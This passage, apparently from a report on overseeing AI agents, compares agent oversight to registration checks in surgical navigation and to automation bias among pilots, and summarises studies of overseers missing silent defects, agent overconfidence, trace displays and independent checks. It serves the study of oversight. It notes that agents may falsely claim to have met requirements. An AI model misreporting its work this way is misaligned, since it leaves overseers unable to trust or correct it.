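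Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how often that happens. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, some of whom said they had noticed their own lack of checking only after something visibly went wrong. Then 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had an obvious fault, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but did not make the checks fail.

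Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, one of each kind, they saw their results and then did three more. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and of the two sets of tasks between participants.

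Participants made 71 attempts at the silent-defect tasks, not counting one participant who did nothing on the last task. They resolved the defect in 28 attempts (39%) and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second). Seeing their earlier mistakes did not noticeably improve participants' judgement of their own work.

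Time was a better sign, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on the others. Some of the difference is probably the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it, so the figures do not show that another five minutes of reading would have caught the rest. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more careful than someone who gave low ones. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye-tracking did not do so reliably.

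In 65 of the 71 attempts, the participant did more than run the compulsory checks, so most of the failures were not due to idleness. In 23 of these, the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In 40, the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not recognize what it meant. In four more, the participant recognized the defect but did not fix it.

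One task shows why the choice of test matters. The agent's code was supposed to add up gym members' charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled items, but it ignored refunds too. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved this defect. In another task, the code merged back-to-back classes that should have stayed separate. Only one of 12 participants resolved that defect, but average confidence on the task was 4.08.

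A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These figures come from only 12 and six people, respectively. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, participants were about as likely to catch silent defects that came after an obvious fault (40%) as those that came before one (39%).

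The 39% figure comes from short exercises with little at stake, in which the researchers planted the defects and made sure they passed the checks, so it does not estimate how often overseers catch defects in ordinary work. Programming experience seemed to help. Beginners resolved about 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

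### How well agents predict their own success

An overseer who does not trust their own confidence might ask the agent how confident it is. The agent's estimates should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the jobs it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. They should also discriminate, with higher numbers for successes than for failures. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. An agent that gave 95% to every success and 85% to every failure would discriminate perfectly, but its 85% would badly mislead anyone who took it literally.

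AI agents have been poor at estimating the chance of success on coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 demanding programming tasks and had a second agent built on the same model review each finished patch. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The estimates also barely distinguished working patches from failed ones, with AUROC scores of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The paper cites concurrent work by Barkan and colleagues (2025), which also found every model overconfident about coding tasks.

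Agents that saw only the task and the existing code scored slightly better on discrimination than agents that also saw the patch, although the differences could have been due to chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing a patch, because the fix depended on knowing an exact setting in another program. A reviewer that saw a plausible-looking patch estimated 82%, and the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on how reasonable a coherent solution looks. A tidy plan might well have the same effect on a human overseer, but their experiment did not test plans or people.

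Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, cut the share of failed patches rated 70% or more from 72% to 45%. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line fix that fetched a missing book identifier. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after following the identifier to the code that builds the program's output and finding that the output still left it out. The method cost about twice as much, at 52 cents a patch instead of 23. For GPT, though, it lowered the ratings of good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude did seem to get better at this, but the sample was too small to be sure.

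Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction about whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Confidence scores are more encouraging on research questions, at least at the end of the search. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence after every step. The last confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures they tried averaged above 0.60, and all stayed below 0.70 until the very end.

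The reason seems to be that agents change direction. On one set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs. An agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador started at 70% confidence and fell to 55% while it tried different combinations of clues. It then found the right man and finished at 95%. The early confidence scores referred to searches that it later abandoned. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the final score to decide whether to start again, which they found worked better than interrupting a run midway.

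The coding agents had a similar problem in the middle of a task. Their confidence usually fell as they worked, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. The two studies' findings differ only for finished work. The studies used different models and different ways of asking about confidence, so there are several possible explanations. One possibility is that a research question includes details the agent can use to check its answer, such as the dates, the school and the ambassadorship, while a patch that looks right may still break a requirement that the reviewer never considers.

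Newer models may judge their own results better, and *CodeActionBench* found large differences between models in this ability. Training can also make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent at each step according to how well its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. The reward uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an agent that states its true chance of success. A standard example is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the environments tested, this training turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal. But an agent trained this way learns to predict whatever counted as success in training. If that was passing a set of tests, its confidence will accurately predict whether it passes tests,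 and the overseer may need to know something else.

### Whether displaying uncertainty helps

Error varies from place to place, so showing that variation is an obvious improvement on a single accuracy figure. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a navigation screen that does this with ellipses around the instrument tip and the target. Each ellipse marks the region that, according to Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick's method, should contain the sideways error 95% of the time. With the five fiducials in the worked example, the surgeon would see a small ellipse near the centre of the fiducials and a wider one at the target, whereas an FRE display would show 1.55 millimetres for both.

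Cho describes two surgical studies from 2025. Cho's own group measured how well indicators of registration uncertainty matched actual accuracy, aiming to give operators a confidence indicator. Geshvadi and colleagues developed a way to show how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field during a virtual tumour removal, so that a surgeon can see where to trust it. Cho reports no results from either study on whether such displays improved surgeons' decisions. Other ways of verifying a registration have weaknesses. Cho mentions an automatic check that failed in over 6% of cases even in the application it was built for. People judging alignments by eye did better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

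The new display may also look more complete than it is. An ellipse based on the TRE formula accounts for the usual errors in locating fiducials, but not for a knocked tracker or a brain that has sunk. If the tissue has moved 5 millimetres, the surgeon will still see a 2-millimetre ellipse, but around the wrong spot. A designer could widen the ellipse to allow for movement, but only with a reasonable estimate of how far the tissue has moved.

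For agents, the equivalent of the single accuracy figure is a percentage beside the finished job, and evidence from coding suggests that it could easily do more harm than good. A percentage beside every step would be worse, since the number means little until the end. Dissanayake and colleagues propose a display closer to the map of the surgical field, showing what the passing checks establish and which requirements they leave untested. They have not tried it, so nobody knows whether people would use it, but it would direct the overseer to a specific place to look, which a percentage cannot do.

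### Choosing a held-out check

To measure a navigation system's TRE, engineers keep some points out of the registration. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, which concerns spinal navigation, used five fiducials to compute the alignment and three other targets to measure the error. *A phantom study to evaluate three different registration platform* did the same in radiotherapy, with a separate group of markers. Because the alignment is not fitted to these points, the error there is a fair sample of the error at other points nearby.

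An accuracy figure, like a surgeon's check of a landmark, may not hold farther from where it was measured. The review *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* (Taleb, Guigou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that registered the scan with a template on the upper jaw. Its error was 1.5 millimetres at the front of the skull and 3.26 at the side. Two systems in the same review had errors of 0.69 and 0.8 millimetres on a plastic head or a cadaver, but 1.19 and 1.97 millimetres on patients. Both differences are reasons to prefer a check on the real job to an accuracy figure from a laboratory or, for an AI agent, a benchmark.

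The same idea applies to the manager who wanted only the wholesale prices raised by 5%. The agent reports that it has updated the list and that its test passed, because every price is now 5% higher. Re-running that test would be like measuring the fit at the fiducials again. The manager should instead look up the price of a retail item, which ought to be unchanged. This is a good check because the intended work and the likely mistake would leave that item with different prices, whereas a wholesale item would have the right price either way.

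No formula measures how closely a test matches a requirement, so the overseer has to judge it. One way is to ask which error would do the most harm and what input would reveal it. In the billing task, a test with a cancelled charge came close to the problem but missed it. If a requirement has a boundary or an exception, the check should cover that case, such as two classes that touch or a refund that exactly cancels a charge.

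Writing down the expected answer before looking at the agent's also helps. The participants who overlooked the evidence in front of them might have noticed the defect if they had first written "should be zero", although nobody has tested this. Trying to work out the answer first shows whether the overseer knows enough to check the work. If they cannot say what the right result would be, someone else should choose the check.

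The agent should not see the check before finishing its work, or it may write code that satisfies only that case. For the same reason, a check no longer counts as held out once the agent has been told what failed. If the manager finds that a retail price has gone up and tells the agent which one, the agent may correct that item alone. The item has then become a fiducial, so the manager needs to look at a different retail price.

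## Dividing attention between the display and the work itself

A held-out check catches an error only where someone thought to look. A manager who looks up one retail price to see whether the agent changed it may not notice that the agent has deleted the row below. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something unexpected in plain view because your attention is on another task.

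In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, people watch a video and count how often the players in white shirts pass a ball. About half of them don't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews 14 papers that looked for the same effect in medical work. In one of these, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 20 missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

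Hiring sharper people probably won't solve the problem. A meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice an unexpected object. The evidence on experience is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But most studies of experts have been too small to show whether experience helps.

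### Dixon's experiment with an overlay

Some navigation systems use augmented reality, drawing their guidance over the live camera picture so that the surgeon doesn't have to keep looking away to a second screen. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) tested how this affects attention. They asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target in a cadaver specimen. They randomly assigned 17 to see the plain camera picture and 15 to see it with outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves added.

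The researchers had placed two surprises close to the target without telling the participants. One was a loose screw, and the other was an optic nerve draped into the sinus, which the researchers classed as a critical complication.

| | Plain view (17 people) | With overlay (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the optic nerve | 7 | 0 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 | 1 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 12 | 1 |
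| Median distance from the target | 4.13 mm | 2.10 mm |

The overlay halved the median error, so a team that measured only accuracy would have called it a clear improvement. But nobody who used it noticed the nerve, even though it outlined optic nerves among other structures. Even with the plain view, five of the 17 people noticed neither surprise.

Hults and colleagues object that a person who spots the screw may start looking for other oddities, so the nerve is no longer unexpected. In the plain-view group, seven people noticed the nerve and seven the screw, but only 12 noticed at least one, so two noticed both. The screw could therefore have prompted at most two of the nerve sightings. This objection doesn't affect the figures for noticing at least one.

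After the task, the researchers asked participants four questions about the surprises, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only 4 of the 32 reported something unusual, and it is unclear which answer counted as noticing. The higher figures in the table therefore depend on prompting, which a surgeon in a real operation would not get.

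### Attempts to reduce the effect

One obvious remedy is to move the guidance off the camera picture. Dixon's group tried this in a follow-up with 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents, using the same two surprises. With guidance on a second monitor, 15 of 25 people noticed the screw, compared with 8 of 25 who had the overlay. Accuracy was about the same in both groups. Only one of the 50 noticed the nerve, and that person was using the overlay. Hults and colleagues suggest that the nerve may have been less conspicuous than in the earlier study.

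A separate screen did not help in another study that they review, in which 50 medical students and junior doctors looked for an aneurysm in a model head. The unexpected object was a surgical clip, which nine of the ten people without guidance noticed. Only four of ten noticed it with guidance on a separate screen, the same as with a wire-mesh overlay or one that appeared on demand. With a solid overlay, only two of ten did. Groups of ten are too small to rank the kinds of guidance, but the separate screen covered nothing, so competition for attention must have caused the drop in how many people using it noticed the clip.

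One study found that overlays had no effect. Its 73 surgeons and residents watched a video of an operation with a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. About a quarter noticed the swab, with or without an overlay. Workload did make a difference, as only 3 of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of each group noticed the suture. The researchers argued that participants in the earlier experiments had been under extra strain because they had to keep a tracked probe in the camera's line of sight. Another possible explanation is that the viewers didn't need the overlay and could ignore it, whereas a surgeon steering by it cannot.

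None of these experiments measured harm. The randomized trial *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) came closer, with 36 experienced surgeons removing gallbladders on a simulator. One group had an overlay with no registration error, which is possible only in simulation. A second group had unaligned guidance beside the operating picture, and a third had no guidance. Both kinds of guidance reduced perforations and serious complications, but the side-by-side display reduced them more than the overlay did. Surgeons also found the overlay more distracting. Better registration would not have helped the overlay group, because theirs was already perfect.

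### Whether looking longer helps

Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024), in *Misjudging the Machine*, tracked people's eyes while they judged how well a CT scan had been aligned with an X-ray image. The study used three types of display. More fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) and longer fixations were both associated with smaller errors. Two measures of how widely and unpredictably the gaze wandered had no significant relationship with error. The type of display affected all four measures, so designers can evidently change how people look at an alignment.

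This evidence is weak. Cho and colleagues recruited 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing but discarded the data from 12, mainly because they shifted position or their glasses interfered with the eye tracker. They report a p-value of 0.016 for the number of fixations, but the result is a correlation. Looking longer may improve judgement, or careful people may both look longer and judge better.

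The radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it show that looking is not the same as checking. Eye-tracking can show that an overseer never looked at a changed file, and so did not check it, but an overseer who did look may still have missed the problem. Eye-tracking was a similarly unreliable guide in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study.

Taking the task more seriously may not be enough either. In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues had university volunteers judge alignments of single vertebrae in either an office or a mock operating room. In the mock operating room, a robot arm made a needle-like movement whenever the participant accepted an alignment. People there clicked about twice as often and felt that their decisions had more impact. They judged 73% of the alignments correctly, compared with 70% in the office. With nine people in each group,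 the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but even with the extra effort, participants misjudged more than a quarter of the alignments.

### Three ways to summarize an agent's work

Someone overseeing an AI agent has to divide attention between its trace and the files or web pages it worked on. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this in three studies of twelve people each, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

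The shopping cart with a missing item came from the first study, which used the ordinary Magentic-UI display. The display showed the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a live browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and they still didn't get the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

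Many participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. The citation design gave the answer and a written justification, with phrases the reader could click to see the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticking those the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum memberships did not want guest passes. It left out most of the process. The full trace was available with every design.

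| Design | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best, but each design was tested on its own three tasks, and some tasks may have been easier to check. Participants also spent over two minutes longer with the specification, including time thinking aloud. They opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some found it confusing to read requirements without an account of how the agent had met them. This confusion may have helped by sending them to the details, a possibility that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave for future work.

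Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other two designs gave an impression of confidence.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Others were reassured because the display contained evidence for each point they could think of.

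Reading the process catches some errors. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Someone reading a list of steps can notice that one is missing, but is much less likely to notice that the agent carried out a sensible step badly. In the aquarium task, the right method is to find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. If the agent follows this method but guesses the five-year-old's ticket 5 dollars too high, the steps will look correct, but its estimate of the saving will be 20 dollars too high.

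A reasonable-looking process is strong evidence that an agent is right only if the agent rarely produces one when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is right 70% of the time, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an overseer who reads the whole account and finds it reasonable should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 70% to (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 71%. Finding the same child's price on the aquarium's own website would be much stronger evidence, because a guess would rarely match it.

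### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted them. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished jobs, four with this interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per job and could use the browser freely.

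Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the improvement could be due to chance. Across all answers, the new interface saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

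Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the improvement came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 on average with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). When they accepted a correct answer, the averages were 5.05 and 4.71. People using the old interface were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer, which could have prompted a second look, while people using the new one were about equally sure either way. Each average for wrong answers comes from only 11 judgements, so the size of the effect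 is uncertain.

The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. The new interface therefore made the agent's claims easier to find but no more reliable. Participants could also use the browser freely, which may have narrowed the gap in accuracy because many simply did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday use.

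### Covering the work and replacing it

In Dixon's experiment, the screw and the nerve were on the same screen as the overlay, and the surgeon only had to notice them. An overseer of an AI agent often sees only the trace and may never open the file or page that the agent changed. However closely they read the trace, they won't find damage that it leaves out. Closing the trace doesn't show them the work either. They still have to open the file, whereas a surgeon who switches off an overlay can already see the patient's anatomy.

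Screenshots lie somewhere in between, because they show the real page, but only the part that the agent had on its screen. In another task in the first Microsoft study, the agent had to list all the tuna appetizers on a cooking website. In most of the runs it got wrong, it did not scroll down to the relevant recipes, although their heading was visible. An attentive person could have noticed the heading and become suspicious, but would have had to open the website to find the missing recipes.

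The participants' instructions differed too. Dixon's surgeons had no reason to expect a screw, whereas people in the second and third Microsoft studies knew they were there to judge whether an answer was right. Missing an error that you are looking for is not inattentional blindness in the strict sense that Hults and colleagues use. Still, participants in all these studies attended to one part of the job at the expense of another. In the third Microsoft study, nine of the twelve participants checked things like arithmetic, where right and wrong are clear, and participants often missed errors elsewhere. A closer parallel to Dixon's experiment would test whether overseers notice when an agent completes its task correctly but deletes an unrelated file along the way. The three Microsoft studies did not test this.

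### What to show first and what to open first

The studies are small, but they support some choices about what an overseer should see first. A display for finished work should start with the original request and the result, followed by anything the agent guessed or could not find. In the aquarium task, the overseer would read "child's ticket price not found, estimated" before reaching the calculation. A requirement the agent only claims to have met should not get the same green tick as one somebody has confirmed.

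The rest of the trace can stay hidden until the overseer has looked at the result and written down a first judgement. This makes a tidy account less likely to influence that judgement. The on-demand overlay in the model head suggests that hiding the trace achieves little by itself, so the overseer has to use the time to look at the work. Similarly, a surgeon could switch off the overlay on reaching the target and examine the plain picture before cutting.

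The trace is worth bringing back when the result looks wrong, because it may be the quickest way to find out where the agent went wrong. It is also worth bringing back while an agent can delete files or spend money, because someone needs to see its actions as they happen.

When a person can recognize a wrong result by looking at it, as with a shopping cart, a calendar or a price list, it makes sense to inspect the result before reading the agent's account. This works less well for a single number or a recommendation, since "you will save 80 dollars" looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. In those cases, the overseer should first check the most doubtful input at its source, such as the child's ticket price on the aquarium's website, and then read how the agent used it.

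A second look should have a different purpose from the first. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. So after checking the prices, the manager should go through the list again looking only for changes that nobody requested, first checking that it has as many rows as yesterday's copy. A colleague who knows nothing about the price rise may be better at this because they have no reason to focus on the price column.

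## Keeping a check that does not depend on the system

A colleague who checks the price list for changes nobody requested has to open the list itself. If the colleague reads the agent's summary instead, both people are relying on the same account, and an error in it will probably mislead them both. A check is independent when its evidence does not pass through the system being tested. If the evidence is the same, adding a second person or looking more carefully helps less than it seems to.

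### Where the evidence comes from

When a surgeon touches the bridge of the nose with a tracked pointer, the screen shows where the computer has placed the tip, while the surgeon can see and feel where it really is. What the surgeon sees and feels does not depend on the registration, so it can differ from what the screen shows. A new X-ray can provide the same kind of check for an instrument deep in bone, because it shows the instrument and the bone in one picture without using the registration. Zooming in on the navigation screen, or asking an assistant to look at it, only gives another reading of the same registration.

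A check can be independent of one fault but not of another. A second tracking camera might reveal that the first is faulty, but if the software uses the same rotation R and translation t for both, a registration error will put the marker in the same wrong place with either camera. An X-ray can confirm that a screw is in the right vertebra, but it can't show whether the brain has sunk, because brain tissue is barely visible on it.

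Pilots face a similar problem. Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) distinguishes coherence (agreement among the instruments) from correspondence (agreement with the world outside the aircraft). She argues that pilots of modern aircraft have to rely on coherence to achieve correspondence, because the instruments are very reliable and in bad weather the pilots may see nothing through the window. In one of her examples, an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode that interpreted their setting of −33 as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. They could have found the mistake without seeing the ground by comparing the setting with the mode.

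Comparing instruments works well when they have separate sensors or settings, because a fault in one will then tend to make them disagree. It works less well in surgical navigation, where a typical screen shows several slices of the scan that all depend on one registration. The slices will agree even when that registration is wrong.

### How much a shared source costs

Suppose the display is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 operations (5%). If touching a landmark misses 20% of these errors, 10 operations (1%) go ahead with an unnoticed error. If a second look at the same screen misses 80%, 40 operations (4%) do. In general, the share of operations that go ahead with an unnoticed error is p × m, where p is the share in which the display is wrong and m is the share of those errors that the check misses.

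Everyday experience is a poor guide to m because m depends only on the rare cases where the display is wrong. If neither check raises false alarms, the landmark matches the display in 96% of operations and the second look matches it in 99%. A hospital that preferred the check with fewer interruptions would choose the second look, which misses four times as many errors as the landmark.

With two checks, the undetected share is p × m₁ × m₂, where m₂ is the share of the first check's misses that the second check also misses. If a second landmark caught 80% of what the first had missed, 2 operations in 1,000 would go ahead with an unnoticed error. But if the surgeon touches the bridge of the nose and then a spot a centimetre away, an error too small to notice at the first will usually be too small to notice at the second. m₂ might then be 90%, leaving 9 operations in 1,000. A spot behind the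 ear would be better, because Furuse and colleagues found larger errors there.

Real checks also reject some correct displays. If the landmark check did so in 10% of the 950 operations where the display was right, it would raise 95 false alarms and 40 true ones. A surgeon who finds that seven alarms in ten are false may start to ignore them, which would raise m.

### Judging an alignment by eye

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have measured how well people perform one such check. In 2D/3D registration, software lines up a CT scan with an X-ray taken during the operation. It searches for the position in which a simulated X-ray, computed from the scan, best matches the real one. A person then compares the two X-rays and accepts or rejects the alignment.

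This check is less independent than it looks because, although the X-ray is new, the software has already adjusted the alignment to fit it, much as it would fit a set of fiducials. Moving the bone a few millimetres towards or away from the X-ray source hardly changes the image, so the match can look good when the depth is wrong. A second X-ray from the side, which the software had not used, would be a better test.

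In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people to judge alignments on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. They compared a neutral display with one that guided attention and one that suggested which features corresponded. People did better than chance with all three, and better with the two new displays than with the neutral one. Even so, the best accuracy was 65.1% when the same error limit applied to every display and 70.4% when each display had its own limit.

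People were about as accurate in the mock operating room as in the office, though Cho and colleagues based this comparison on only six images per person. Those in the mock operating room felt a greater need to be careful and reported a larger rise in workload, but they felt no more responsible for the outcome and were not significantly more confident.

Visible landmarks do not make the task easy either. In *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions*, Condino, Cutolo and colleagues (2023) drew computer models of the teeth, gums or orthodontic brackets over pictures from a jaw operation, adding errors of known size. 36 people judged 114 of these images. The median true positive rate was highest with the brackets, at 79.2%, and the median true negative rate was highest with the incisors, at 64.3%. These rates measure success separately on good and bad alignments, so even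 with the best landmark for each, people typically misjudged about a fifth of one kind and over a third of the other. Experience with augmented reality made no difference, and some directions of error were harder to see than others.

### A second opinion from an AI

If people judge alignments poorly, an AI might help them. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accept or reject registrations of the pelvis, counting an average error below 2 millimetres as acceptable. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged registrations without help, with the model's opinion, and with its opinion plus an explanation. The explanation showed whether the model was certain and included a heat map of the areas that had most influenced it.

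| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the AI's opinion | 71% |
| People with the AI's opinion and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The AI alone | 76% |
| Someone who rejected every registration | 72.2% |

The last row was not one of the study's conditions but is calculated from its published proportions. Because 72.2% of the registrations in the full test set were bad, rejecting all of them would be correct 72.2% of the time. That would beat every human condition, but it would be useless in an operating room, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether any of these arrangements would make an operation safer.

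The human figures are also estimates. Participants saw a set in which the AI was wrong half the time, and the researchers reweighted the results to match the full set, where it was wrong 24% of the time. People will probably rely less on an adviser they notice is often wrong, so they might rely on the AI more in ordinary use. The gap between 71% and 68.1% is too small to interpret. Each person judged 12 registrations per condition. If the set was balanced, that means three of each kind per person and 15 of each kind across all participants. One different answer about a bad registration that the AI had correctly rejected would then move the weighted accuracy by 3.6 points, which is more than the gap.

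Participants did well when the AI was right and struggled to override it when it was wrong. They reported trusting it more and finding it more helpful when it gave explanations, but the explanations improved their judgement only modestly, and only for some of its errors. The AI worked from the same two pictures as the participants, so its opinion could draw their attention to something they had missed but added no new evidence about the patient.

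How much an operator should trust each of the AI's answers depends on how common bad registrations are. In the test set, about 45% of the registrations that the AI accepted were bad, while 91% of its rejections were right. If only 5% of registrations were bad, as in the earlier example, and the AI's error rates on good and bad registrations stayed the same, about 1.7% of the registrations it accepted would be bad, but more than four in five of its rejections would be false alarms. An operator who had learned from the test set to trust rejections and doubt acceptances would then be trusting the less reliable answer.

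### Evidence that people have but do not use

An independent source is no help if nobody consults it, or if people see it and follow the machine anyway. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared flight-simulator crews using a paper checklist with crews using two kinds of electronic checklist during an engine shutdown. They concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its account of the system's state instead of looking at the system. Working from memory had a similar effect.

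*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots followed the automated checklist when it wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it and gave them the evidence to correct the mistake. With the traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. For the automated checklist, m in the earlier calculation was therefore 75%.

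Trust in the machine does not fully explain such errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. They followed the aid this often even though they underestimated its accuracy, rating it at about 82% when it was 94%.

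The same students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still raised the overall score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. A manager who looked only at the overall score would have kept the aid without learning that it made people worse at noticing the events it missed.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two failings that can produce the same wrong action. In weak automation bias, a person does not look at contradictory evidence that is easily available. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Putting the gauge beside the recommendation, or making someone read the gauge aloud before acting, may be enough to correct weak bias. Strong bias calls for a rule about which source takes precedence, such as "if the gauge and the checklist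 disagree, do not shut down the engine until you know why".

In later simulations with students and professional pilots, two-person crews were still prone to automation bias, even after explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. Training about the bias itself and the errors it causes reduced the number of events that students missed.

### Whether reliance erodes the ability to check

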